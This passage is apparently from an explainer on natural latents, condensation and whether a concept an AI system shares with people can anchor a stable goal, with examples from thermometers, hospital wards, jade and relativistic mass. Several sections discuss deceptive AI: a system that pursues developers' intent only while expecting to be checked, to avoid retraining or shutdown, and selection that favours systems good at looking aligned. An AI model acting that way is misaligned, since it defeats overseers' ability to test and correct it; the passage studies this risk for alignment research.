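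The winning side is nearly redundant, but it is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and knowing that heads won doesn't explain this. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 of these remain once the winner is known. The theorem shows that any variable that fully explains why the batches resemble each other will almost determine which side won.

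### Where natural latents exist

In the exact case, two observables have a natural latent exactly when each of them determines some shared quantity and they are independent once its value is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a deterministic constraint between the observables.

For example, suppose a marble is in a box with a solid wall down the middle. X₁ is its position now, and X₂ is its position after someone has shaken the box for an hour. You can tell from either position which half the marble is in, and nothing else about the first position helps to predict the second. The half is therefore an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents whenever part of a system's state stays fixed while the rest becomes independent of its starting value. The fixed part is also the kind of information that survives in the telephone theorem.

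A standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate chunks of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so in principle their motion would reveal the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree. The chunks have the same temperature, so either one is enough to determine it, which gives redundancy. Collisions have scrambled everything else, so someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk from the molecules in the other, which gives mediation. Mediation fails for chunks that touch, because a molecule leaving one may be entering the other.

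The match is only approximate, as it would be for any continuous quantity. No chunk reveals the temperature to the twentieth decimal place, so the exact temperature isn't redundant. Rounding it to a precision that both chunks support makes it nearly redundant, but the rounded value no longer accounts for everything the chunks have in common. For example, if the true value is near the top of a rounding interval, both chunks will reflect this. Coarser rounding reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error, and no choice of rounding removes both.

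Whether a latent is natural also depends on how the data is divided into observables. If each of 1,000 rolls of a die is a separate observable, no single roll gives much information about the bias, so redundancy fails badly. If X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ the other 500, each half gives about the same estimate of the bias, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent. Similarly, a paw is enough to identify a dog, but a single molecule isn't.

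Many distributions have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Often two things share information that can't be read clearly enough from either one alone, as with one sensor on each side of the valve. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this. Apart from Carol's coin, their examples are informal, and they don't calculate the errors for "tree" or any other everyday concept.

### What the theorem assumes

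The guarantee depends on several assumptions about Alice and Bob, each of which can fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| They give the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ | Bob knows that both thermometers came from a faulty batch, and Alice does not |
| They divide what they observe into the same parts | Alice separates the left of the tank from the right, and Bob separates fast molecules from slow ones |
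| Each one's latent variables explain the whole dependence between X₁ and X₂ | Bob's only latent variable is the season, which explains part of why the two sides agree |
| Both are Bayesian agents with probabilities over latent variables | One of them follows rules of thumb that don't amount to a probability model |

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about everything else. A Newtonian and a relativist give nearly the same forecasts for a falling apple, so in this setting the Newtonian's natural latents should still exist in the relativist's model. However, although Wentworth and Lorell include error terms for failures of mediation and redundancy, their statement of the theorem requires the two agents to agree exactly. An AI system that predicts better than people do will not agree with them exactly, even about ordinary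 things.

The assumption of a common division is open to the earlier objection about the two particles and the wall, where a change of variables made a shared fact disappear. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, but the mathematics doesn't require this or specify which division to use.

Bob's latent variables are more likely to mediate between X₁ and X₂ if Alice treats them all as one variable. Suppose a neural network reads X₁ and predicts X₂, and all the information passes through one layer. If the predictions are right, the activity of the whole layer mediates between X₁ and X₂. Any natural latent is then a function of that activity, but it may be spread over thousands of neurons, with no single neuron representing it.

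The comparison also needs a way to relate variables from two different models. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* considers two agents who study the same spreadsheet and assumes that they build their models independently, so one agent's latent variables are related to the other's only through the data. The exact version of the 2025 theorem doesn't need this assumption, because if *A* is natural, it is a function of X₁, which Bob's model already contains.

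One gap is whether the strict definition of redundancy is as general as the looser one Wentworth and Lorell used earlier. In the looser version, the *stochastic* natural latent, each part must support the same probabilities for the latent but need not determine its value. This fits more cases but gives a less satisfying guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever an approximate stochastic one does. According to an update in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, that proof had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

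### Condensation: many concepts that overlap

A natural latent is a single variable that has to account for everything the parts of a system have in common. Three or more parts often share information unevenly. Suppose three houses send reports to an energy company. All three reports include whether the weather is freezing or mild. Houses 1 and 2 are on the same street, and their reports also include whether it has power. Each house also reports whether anyone is at home there. These five facts are independent fair bits.

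These reports have no natural latent. The weather is the only thing all three reveal, and it doesn't explain why houses 1 and 2 always agree about the power. A variable that did explain it would have to include the power, and the report from house 3 contains nothing about that. Yet the obvious way to describe the situation uses both concepts, the weather for all three houses and the power for houses 1 and 2.

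Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, deals with this kind of structure. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks look up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags listing the questions it helps answer. A clerk fetches every notebook whose tags include any of the visitor's questions, and the only quantity to minimize is the amount of text carried. The notebooks stand for latent variables, and the answers stand for the *given variables*, Eisenstat's term for what the latent variables have to account for.

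Let X(S) be the answers to a set S of questions, and let Y(T) be the notebook whose tags are the set T. The *conditioned score* of S adds up the contents of the notebooks that the clerk fetches:

score(S) = Σ H(Y(T) | all notebooks whose tags include T and more), summed over every T that overlaps S

The score conditions on notebooks with wider tags because the clerk always fetches them too. In Demski's example, a clerk who fetches the notebook on fluid mechanics also fetches the one on differential equations, so the first notebook doesn't need to explain differential equations. The score can never be lower than H(X(S)), the entropy of the answers, because the clerk has to carry at least that much information. If the score equals this minimum for every set of questions, the condensation is *perfect*.

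For the three houses, the table compares the minimum with three ways the company can file the reports: keep each report whole, compress all of them into one file, or sort the facts by the houses they concern.

| Question is about | Minimum (bits) | Whole reports | One compressed file | Sorted by houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Houses 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Houses 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
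| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

If the reports are kept whole, the clerk has to carry several copies of the weather information. A compressed file is as short as possible overall, but the clerk has to carry all of it to answer any question. Only the sorted version, with one notebook for the weather, one for the street's power and one for each household, lets the clerk carry the minimum for every question. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski calls this advantage local relevance, meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

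Eisenstat proved that two people who condense the same given variables well must end up with matching concepts. In the perfect case, for any set of tags T, all of one person's notebooks whose tags include T together determine the other person's notebooks whose tags include T, and vice versa. Single notebooks need not match. For example, Alice's notebook for houses 1 and 2 might record whether the power is on, while Bob's might record whether the weather and power are in one of the combinations "mild and on" or "freezing and off". Neither notebook determines the other by itself, but either one does when combined with the notebook on the weather.

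The result that two natural latents must determine each other is a special case of the agreement theorem. If some variables have a natural latent, filing that latent under all the tags and each variable under its own tag gives a perfect condensation. But the agreement theorem requires both Alice and Bob to organise their information efficiently, whereas Alice's guarantee from a natural latent holds as long as Bob's latent variables mediate, even if he organises them badly.

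Perfect condensations don't always exist either. Suppose we toss two fair coins and a third variable records whether they match. Each variable contains one bit and any two contain two bits, so no two variables share any information. The notebooks for all three questions must therefore contain three bits. But the three variables together contain only two bits, since any two determine the third. Demski points out that sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

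*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes *almost perfect condensation*, a looser standard for cases that fall short of perfect condensation. Besides a limit on size, it requires that a large enough sample of the variables a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent, and that latents depend on one another only through the wider latents they share. If no two latents cover nearly the same given variables, the concepts in two such models should match one to one. Otherwise, a small group of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these consequences informally, without written proofs.

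His example uses many dice, each with its own unknown bias. Every observation is the sum of rolls from two different dice, and every die contributes to many observations. The biases then form an almost perfect condensation, with overlapping concepts that two observers would both recover. He admits that the example is artificial and would like better ones. A tree and its branches are a harder case. Someone can work out roughly where a tree stands without looking at one small twig, so "tree" and "twig" separate cleanly. A branch that makes up a third of the tree doesn't, because an observer who ignores it no longer has a good idea of the tree's shape. Two good models might then divide the tree at different places.

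*Almost perfect condensation* was at first a separate idea from the conditioned score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) connects them by splitting the amount by which the score exceeds its minimum into two nonnegative parts. One is the dependence among latent variables that the wider ones don't explain, and the other is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the answers are known. If the score is close to its minimum, both parts are small, which implies all of Eisenstat's conditions except the one on size. The converse requires a stronger version of the condition about samples.

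Condensation explains how a mind could have many concepts at different scales better than a single natural latent does, but it is an odd model of minds in some ways. Demski notes that it ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. Both agents also need to start from the same given variables, so the problem of needing a common division into variables remains. Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory makes concepts too objective and prefers to speak of what different agents have in common. Demski replies that the current mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because under its conditions there is a single correct set of latent variables, apart from relabelling.

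### Identifiability in machine learning

Machine learning researchers study a similar question under the name *identifiability*. They suppose that hidden factors generated the data, such as the objects in a pictured scene, and ask when every model that fits the data must recover the same factors, apart from harmless changes such as relabelling. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2025) base their answer on the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, and express this as a condition on the derivatives of the function that turns concepts into data. They recommend training a network to compress and reconstruct its inputs, with penalties for using too much latent capacity and for letting concepts interact during reconstruction. On synthetic pictures of objects, they found that such a network separated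 the objects about as well as existing models with more explicit built-in assumptions about objects. Identifiability theorems of this kind restrict how the world produces the data and what sort of model the learner uses. Wentworth and Lorell instead allow Bob any latent variables that mediate, but place a stricter condition on Alice's.

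## From a shared concept to a stable goal: the argument and its premises

The theorem about Alice and Bob compares two world models, and neither of them contains a goal. Suppose Alice's model is the one an AI system has today, and Bob's is the one it will have after another year of learning. If today's concept of a living patient is a function of next year's variables, a goal about living patients might keep its meaning, but several other things would have to be true as well. Wentworth's writings supply most of the pieces, though he doesn't line them up as a single argument. It has five premises:

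1. The target concept is natural for the system's present model.
2. The variables of the later model determine that concept.
3. The later model keeps the concept in a form that the system can use.
4. Training attached the goal to this concept and not to a proxy.
5. Further learning leaves the goal attached to it.

If all five premises hold, the goal keeps its referent. A model that keeps a concept in usable form also determines it. The list states the two claims separately because the mathematics of natural latents supports only the weaker one, that the later variables determine the concept. The mathematics doesn't involve goals, so the claims about what the goal is attached to need other support.

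### How natural the concept has to be

On a hospital ward, a pulse, regular breathing, warm skin and a sensible answer each nearly always show that a patient is alive, so "alive" is close to redundant over these signs. But it does not mediate between them, because even among living patients a fast pulse and fast breathing tend to occur together, for example during a fever. Strictly speaking, then, "alive" is not a natural latent over these signs.

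For a goal to carry over to a later model, that model's latent variables must mediate, but the old concept only has to be redundant. "Alive" can carry over even if it leaves most of what its signs share unexplained, as long as it can be inferred from each sign. The first premise could therefore require redundancy alone, a condition that more of the concepts people use every day should meet.

Naturalness also comes in degrees. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* gives the example of the concept "head or thumb, but no other body part". People can form this concept, but it would hardly occur to anyone looking at a photograph, whereas "tree" comes to mind at once. The reviewer thinks a concept's prominence depends partly on the world and partly on what the learner expects in advance, such as that patterns recur and that each occupies a limited region of space and time. The reviewer thinks future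 learning algorithms will share these expectations even more than today's do, because they are so useful.

### Which new predictions matter

A more capable system will revise some of its predictions, and the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell requires the two models to agree about the chosen observables X₁ and X₂. Even there, some disagreement is harmless. Let X₁ be the readings from the top half of the water tank and X₂ the readings from the bottom half. Define "warm" as whatever the old model's rule computes from the top half, and then use the later model's probabilities for everything. The earlier bound becomes:

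H(warm | later latents) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | later latents) + H(warm | X₂)

The first term on the right is the part of the connection between the two halves that the later model doesn't explain. The second is the uncertainty about the old verdict that remains after seeing only the bottom half. If the later model explains the connection well, the concept is at risk only when the second term grows, which happens when the later model expects the halves to disagree about whether the tank is warm.

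Suppose warm and cold are equally common, and the halves err equally often in both directions. If the later model predicts a disagreement in one of every thousand readings, the second term is about 0.011 bits. The term rises to 0.08 bits for one in a hundred and 0.47 bits for one in ten, as for the valve with one sensor on each side.

| What the system learns | What happens to "the tank is warm" |
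|---|---|
| The neighbour's roof leaks | Nothing, because the theorem concerns only the readings from the tank |
| Power cuts are common in January, so the tank is cold more often | Nothing, because the halves still agree about when it is cold |
| The halves also share a slow build-up of limescale | The later variables still determine it, and the model has another shared variable beside it |
| Hot water collects at the top, so the halves often disagree | The guarantee lapses |

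In the last case, the later model may well represent a separate temperature for each half, and someone again has to decide which water the goal was about.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether their work is likely to carry over into future theories, as Newtonian concepts carried over into relativity. The same applies to goals, because a better model differs from its predecessor mainly where the predecessor was wrong. A developer who wants a lasting goal should therefore choose a concept that connects observables the current model predicts well, and be wary of one whose parts the system has rarely seen.

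### Concepts that are present but not usable

A later model might contain enough information to determine whether each patient is alive, yet contain nothing that the system could plan with. The simulation of every molecule is one example. Wentworth describes a stranger one in the AXRP interview, in which a system encrypts all its sensor input, does all its computation on the encrypted data, and decrypts the result just before acting. Its behaviour could be optimal, but anyone who looked inside would see what looks like noise and find nothing resembling a patient.

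So good behaviour alone does not force a system to have usable concepts. Wentworth suspects that the extra structure comes from the way training and evolution select systems. Both tend to find solutions that still work after small changes to the system or its data, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions. This conjecture about training methods doesn't follow from the theorem.

Limited capacity also pushes a system to summarise, but Wentworth claims this only for the foreseeable future. A system with far more memory would be under less pressure to summarise, although it would need an absurd amount before it could do without the concept of a tree.

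To check the goal, people must also be able to find the concept. Natural latents specify which information a good model has to pass along, but they specify much less about how the model represents it. Wentworth lists this among the unsolved problems in *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research strategy. In practice, researchers who look inside a network guess how it represents concepts. They examine single neurons, directions in the activity of many neurons, or components of the network's weights, and often find that a single unit responds to several unrelated things.

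In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth argues that a network can seem hopelessly complicated because people describe it in the wrong units. Someone who insists on describing it as a decision tree, for example, will need a gigantic tree. He may be right, but this argument could be used to explain away any failure to find a concept. His evidence from biology is better. He expected evolved cells to be beyond human understanding until he read Uri Alon's textbook on the circuits that recur in them.

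### What training can point at

Even if an AI system has the concept in usable form, training still has to attach the goal to it, and a training objective can't depend directly on variables that are latent, or unobserved, for the developers who write it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a drone that streams the same camera and laser-scanner feeds to an AI system and a human. The size and shape of the objects in front of the drone are latent for both, even if the AI system estimates them much better. The developers can therefore reward the system for what the feeds show, but not directly for what is in front of the drone.

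In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how a system's goal might end up aimed at the right concept anyway. Developers first train the system only to predict a large amount of data. With luck, it learns a simple internal variable for the thing they care about. They then train it on a much smaller set of human judgements. The system could work out from scratch how those judgements come about, but reusing the variable it already has is easier. Wentworth is writing about human values, but he notes that the same reasoning applies to other tasks.

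The reviewer with the head-or-thumb example compares this to meeting someone who doesn't speak your language and points at two power outlets in turn. You conclude that they mean power outlets, not "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". If a trained system has a million concepts, and each label rules out half of the remaining ones, about twenty labels are enough to identify one. Another reviewer makes the point in terms of learning theory, saying that labels are scarce, observations are plentiful, and a target that is simple to describe in terms of the observed world needs fewer labels.

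The labels are still only a proxy. Suppose nurses label each patient as well or unwell from the charts, and in 5% of cases the charts mislead them in the same way, because sedated patients look calm. A system that learns the target, "the patient is well", will disagree with the labels in those cases, so it will score worse than a system that learns how nurses read charts. The more accurately the labels reflect the labelling process, the more training on them rewards a system for modelling that process.

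Wentworth suggests hoping for labels that are good enough to show that the target concept is useful but noisy enough to hide the details of how people produced them. He calls this range a window and admits that it may not exist.

A rough calculation shows how it could open and close. Suppose the learner prefers the explanation that takes the fewest bits, counting both the explanation itself and the labels it fails to predict. Naming one of the learner's million concepts takes about 20 bits. An explanation of how nurses read charts has to be built up and takes 100 bits more. Patients are well and unwell equally often.

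The target concept then beats random guessing after about 28 labels. The model of the nurses also predicts the 5% of cases that the target gets wrong, which saves about 0.29 bits per label, so it overtakes the target after about 350. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the target needs about 90 labels to beat random guessing, but the model of the nurses needs about 1,800 to overtake it, because its advantage shrinks to 0.056 bits per label. Random errors therefore widen the range of label counts over which the target leads.

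But the system might already have the concept "what a nurse would write on this chart" because it has read many charts. Naming that concept would also take about 20 bits. The concept would fit the labels better from the start, so the window would never open. A more capable predictor is more likely to have such a concept.

### Wentworth's estimates

Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they do, he put the chance of alignment by this path at 10 to 20%, for an overall chance of about 10%. He guessed that the long-run chance was perhaps half that. He later clarified, saying almost everyone had misread this point, that he is confident that the inputs to values, such as trees and people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are.

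He expects most of the objectives people train on to fail, because even a little data is enough to reveal the difference between the objective and what they want. His scenario relies on people trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. He expects the main failure to come from this selection, because it favours systems that are good at appearing to behave well. He calls this deception, though the system need not intend to deceive.

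Even if the method succeeds once, Wentworth thinks it is "unlikely to be highly reliable or robust to scale". Instead of simply repeating it on each more powerful system, developers would have to use the first aligned system to find better methods, without a sure way to tell that it was aligned. In the method's favour, a system that really pursued the right concept could design its successor without passing on a distorted goal, whereas one that only tried to look right would build a successor that was better at looking right.

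The reviewers disagreed about how much of this to accept. The reviewer who gave the power outlet example thought 10% was much too high, because developers would still have to choose the right concepts and detect when those concepts stop applying. The reviewer who recast the idea in learning theory found it important but somewhat too optimistic, because natural abstractions can reduce the data the system needs but not eliminate it, and someone still needs a correct account of how the data relates to what people want. The calculation about the nurses supports the second reviewer. It worked only because the explanation of the labels was complex, and the explanation won't necessarily be complex just because the target is natural.

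### Representing a goal without pursuing it

A poacher needs as good a concept of a rhinoceros as a ranger does. The concept's naturalness is a reason to expect both to have it, but it doesn't explain why the ranger protects the animal. An AI system on a hospital ward could likewise accurately represent whether each patient is well and use that information to predict which charts the inspectors will question.

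The most serious objection to moving from shared concepts to stable goals is that a system may understand exactly what its developers intend but act accordingly only while it expects them to check, because it doesn't want them to retrain it or switch it off. If capable systems share human concepts, this failure becomes easier, because a system needs to know what its developers want in order to pass their tests. The objection doesn't show that such a system is likely, but it does show that finding the intended concept inside a system is no evidence about whether the system has adopted it as a goal or only uses it to pass tests.

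The two cases differ inside the system. Suppose a researcher overwrote the ward system's estimate for one patient to "unwell", while every chart still looked normal and no inspection was due. A system that pursued the patients' health should send for a doctor, while one that pursued approval would have little reason to unless it expected someone to find out that the patient was unwell. The test works only if the researcher has found the right variable and the system doesn't notice the interference.

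### Goals that come loose later

A goal that starts out tied to the right concept can shift to something else. In most current training, the same updates that improve a network's predictions can also change its goals, and the naturalness of the original concept does not prevent this. Once the developers reward something new, the system may keep its concept of a healthy patient while its behaviour comes to depend on something else.

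A less obvious problem arises when the concept becomes more precise. *The pointer resolution problem* describes an eighteenth-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls while deciding whether to eat meat. A helpful person could explain modern theories of welfare, or answer the underlying question that the word "soul" stood for. The altruist cares about something real, but "soul" identifies it poorly, and several better concepts could replace it.

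An AI system's early concept may be similarly vague, because a system learns a representation only as precisely as its training requires. A goal attached to that concept could produce the right behaviour for a while. Once the system learns finer distinctions, the goal can follow any of several refinements of the concept. If each refinement is itself a natural concept, the hypothesis doesn't determine which one the goal should follow.

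### Retargeting the search

Wentworth calls his preferred method *retargeting the search* and presents it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A *search* here is a process inside the system that takes a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. It is *retargetable* if the same process works for many goals, as a route planner works for any destination. The method has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended target.
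2. Find its internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

If this worked, it would meet the fourth premise without needing the window. The developers would write the target into the system, so how nurses label charts would no longer matter. It would also help with the fifth premise, because the developers could repeat the procedure as the system learned and on each successor. Wentworth expects they would have to retarget the system regularly during training, while its search was still forming, so that it never became capable with the wrong goal.

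The method depends on finding the concept each time, so it relies more heavily on the second and third premises. It also requires the system to have a search process that can be used for different goals. Wentworth expects capable systems to have one, because people can pursue very different goals without being redesigned for each. Within a couple of years, for example, one acquaintance's job included finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and writing moderation rules for a website.

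A commenter doubts that AI systems will be organised this way. A computer that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it generates ten and picks the best, most of the intelligence went into generating them, and changing how it picks may achieve little. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If someone told it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its skill at judging which moves win games and its tables of solved endgames would be nearly useless.

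Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not on the goal. In a maze, a search can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide for any start and finish. He adds that a system may run its search repeatedly on smaller problems, so developers should change only the outermost search and let it set its own subgoals. The first commenter accepts that a learned program could have this design, but expects real systems to rely more on skills tuned to their training.

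The dispute affects what a successful edit would show. Suppose engineers retarget the ward system at the patients' health, but it learned to propose plans over years of producing tidy charts. Its stated target would be correct, but its plans would still lean towards tidy charts, and an auditor who read only the target would miss this.

*The pointer resolution problem* argues that retargeting the system only once would also leave the goal open to the vagueness of the altruist's "soul". It suggests making retargeting part of every training step, for instance by rewarding the system for aiming at the intended concept, so that the system refines the concept as it learns. But the developers would then need a good specification of the target, and training on a weak one would bring back the proxy problem.

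Wentworth doesn't think retargeting is robust enough to try on a superintelligence. It leaves open which target to choose, and a slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a system that optimises hard. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in a system's internal language than "human values". He also wants the system to be competent enough to handle ontological shifts, since the target might otherwise lose its meaning. His 2025 plan ends with retargeting, though he and his colleagues are still working on the theory of abstraction that they think it needs.

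### What an auditor would gain

The owner of the heating system that the auditor examined last year has since replaced it with one that a developer trained from scratch. If the temperature of the water is natural, the auditor has good reason to expect that the new network's variables determine it. She can run the old test cases through the network and look for a quantity that follows the temperature, without guessing what concepts the new system might use. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hoped for something like this, a way to translate a concept found in one system into its successors.

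If she finds no such quantity, the system may lack the concept or her tools may be inadequate, and either way she can't vouch for the goal. If she does find one, the system may still use it only to predict what the owner will notice. To test this, she could set the quantity to 15 °C while the thermometer reads 20 °C and see whether the heater comes on.

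## How a natural concept can fail: better theories and changed worlds

The auditor's test assumes that "the temperature of the water" still means one thing when she applies it to the new network. That assumption could fail if the new system understands the tank better than the old one did, or if the tank itself has changed, for example because the system had a pump fitted to it.

Better theories have been changing human concepts for centuries. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is, expect the concepts that last to match real divisions in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* entry gives the chemical elements as the standard example. But some concepts that were useful for a long time turned out to cover two things, or nothing.

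### What "water" referred to in 1750

The best-known account of how a word keeps its referent while theories change comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), he imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. At ordinary temperatures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have detected the difference, and a speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had exactly the same thoughts. Putnam argues that "water" on Earth nevertheless referred to H₂O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, so an Earth speaker who visited Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water" would have been wrong.

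When someone points at a glass and says "this is water", Putnam takes them to mean that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Whether two samples are the same liquid depends on their important physical properties, which may take a century of research to identify. Chemistry therefore corrected people's mistakes about water without changing what they had been talking about. Putnam expresses this by calling "water" *rigid*, Saul Kripke's word for a term that refers to the same thing in every possible world where it refers to anything.

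Individual speakers don't need to know the test either. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because other people in his community can tell the two apart.

If an AI system's goal worked like the word "water" in Putnam's account, a better theory would only make the system better at pursuing the same target. But his account depends on what speakers intend when they point at a sample, and a developer who trains a system on labelled samples can't assume that the system has any such intention. The goal might attach to the samples' shared underlying property, or to the test that the system currently applies to them. In 1750, both criteria would have picked out the same liquid everywhere on Earth, and would have differed only on Putnam's imagined Twin Earth, where a different liquid passes the same tests.

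The guarantee for natural latents is that someone with the later model can recover the old test's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A developer who wants Putnam's kind of stability would have to train the system to treat its current test as fallible evidence about the samples. The system could also defer to experts, as Putnam does about elms, though this gets harder once it knows more than they do.

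### When the samples don't settle it

Putnam allows for bad samples. If the glass used to define "water" turns out to contain gin, the speaker doesn't want the definition to stand, and some fallback applies. Historical cases are harder to handle, because the samples met everyone's standards at the time.

| Concept | What people later found | Candidates for the old referent |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | A quantity that depends on how entropy changes with energy | One |
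| Newtonian mass | Two quantities that almost coincide at low speeds | Two |
| Jade | Two minerals, nephrite and jadeite | Two |
| Phlogiston | No such substance | None |

Newton's followers believed that an object's mass was the same for every observer, and that its momentum was its mass times its velocity. In relativity, no quantity fits both beliefs. The *proper mass* *m* is the same for every observer, but momentum is the velocity times the *relativistic mass*, *m*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). For a one-kilogram parcel on an airliner, the two masses differ by about a third of a nanogram. At 87% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is twice the proper mass.

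Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact of the matter about whether the Newtonians' word "mass" meant rest mass or relativistic mass. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the word *partially referred* to both. Not all physicists accept that there are two kinds of mass to choose between. Okun (1989) argues in *The Concept of Mass* that modern relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, which does not vary with velocity. Petkov replies in *On Relativistic Mass* that mass measures how strongly a particle resists acceleration, and that this resistance grows as the particle approaches the speed of light. Better measurements won't end this dispute, because both sides use the same equations. A goal such as "keep the parcel's mass under one kilogram" is clear enough on an airliner whichever side is right, but on a fast enough spacecraft someone would have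 to choose a definition.

The history of jade raises the same problem without any difficult physics. Levy's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* reviews Joseph LaPorte's book of the same title, which uses this history against Putnam. Chinese craftsmen worked nephrite for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite. They saw at once that jadeite was a different mineral, so they were in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth. On Putnam's view they should have refused to call it jade, but after some debate they extended the word to cover it.

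LaPorte concludes that scientists discover facts about minerals and animals, but that people decide which things the words apply to. On his view, the word was already vague before the discovery, though no one had noticed. His other examples make this plausible. "Topaz" once meant a yellow stone, and people extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure. Stones with a ruby's structure but another colour, however, do not count as rubies. Zoologists who found that platypuses lay eggs could have ruled that they were not mammals. The facts still rule out many classifications, such as classing whales as rodents.

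Levy finds the jade case underdeveloped. The Chinese sometimes marked the difference between the two minerals, so calling both "jade" may be no more than a habit, like calling koalas "bears". *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018) also rejects LaPorte's account of jade, and argues for separating scientific kinds from the kinds of common speech. Whoever is right about the history, a system trained to collect jade when all the samples were nephrite could not learn from mineralogy whether its owner would want jadeite, because that depends on why the owner wanted jade.

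A goal can remain sensible after the theory behind it is rejected. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle went out in a closed jar because the air could hold no more of it. Phlogiston does not exist, but a mine owner who wanted to keep the air from filling with it had a sensible aim, which was to keep enough oxygen in the air. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (Schurz, 2011) builds on a theorem about such cases. If an old theory succeeded in some domain and its replacement succeeds there too, then under natural conditions the old terms that were responsible for the success correspond, within that domain, to terms of the new theory. Schurz illustrates this with phlogiston and mass.

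Natural latents are similarly limited to a domain, since their guarantee covers only the observables on which the two models agree. Phlogiston theory worked for mine air, but a goal that took the system outside the domain where the theory worked would not have the same protection.

These cases can't show how often concepts fail, because philosophers choose them for being difficult and rarely write about concepts that kept their referents, such as "the Moon". The general claim that new theories change what terms refer to also has less support than the famous examples suggest. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* examines the dispute between Putnam and Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and concludes that reference can change but that Kuhn's side has not established its thesis.

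A system might also redraw a concept without replacing any theory. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a scheme in which concepts compete to explain each new piece of experience, and the one that gives the shorter description absorbs it. Concepts therefore grow, split and merge as experience accumulates, much as "planet" changed when astronomers dropped Pluto. Hu sees a benefit in this, since two agents with similar experience could rebuild the same concept from a few examples. But a goal attached to such a concept would change whenever the concept's boundary moved, and the boundary would move to shorten descriptions, which need not have anything to do with why someone wanted the goal.

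### Is temperature a choice too?

Temperature is the success in the table and the standard example of a natural latent. A recent critique of the natural abstraction hypothesis argues that even this case depends on an observer's choices. To define a gas's entropy, physicists count the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and physicists have to divide them into cells and count those. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of a cell, and a different division gives a different entropy.

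The choice of cell size doesn't affect the temperature. Halving the width of the cells raises the entropy of a given quantity of gas by the same amount whatever the gas's energy, and temperature depends only on how much the entropy rises when the energy does.

Choices about what to distinguish are a more serious problem. Suppose a partition separates a mole of neon-20 from a mole of neon-22 at equal temperature and pressure, and someone removes it. The entropy rises by about 11.5 joules per kelvin for a physicist whose description separates the two isotopes, but doesn't change for one whose description treats them as the same gas. So the critic has a good case about entropy. But both physicists measure the same temperature before and after, so a goal about temperature would keep its meaning despite the disagreement.

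The critic also points out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a gas, it corresponds to the energy of molecular motion, but radiation has a temperature too and contains no molecules. Temperature therefore cannot just be molecular motion. This is less of a problem for natural latents, because two regions of radiation in equilibrium can satisfy mediation and redundancy just as two regions of gas can. If anything, a concept that applies to such different systems looks more natural.

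The critic's broader objection is that physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own ontology at its own scale, so a system trained on data from every scale might never arrive at one unified set of concepts. For example, treating light as rays works well for lenses, but ray theory predicts infinite brightness where rays focus. Wave theory instead predicts a pattern of fringes there, which ray theory cannot describe. A unified set of concepts may indeed be out of reach, but a goal only needs its own concept to hold at the scale where people care about it, and the critic accepts that systems may well agree over a wide range of human scales. The objection matters more for a system that pursues a human-scale goal by engineering at the scale of molecules, because the concepts in its goal and those in its plans would belong to different theories.

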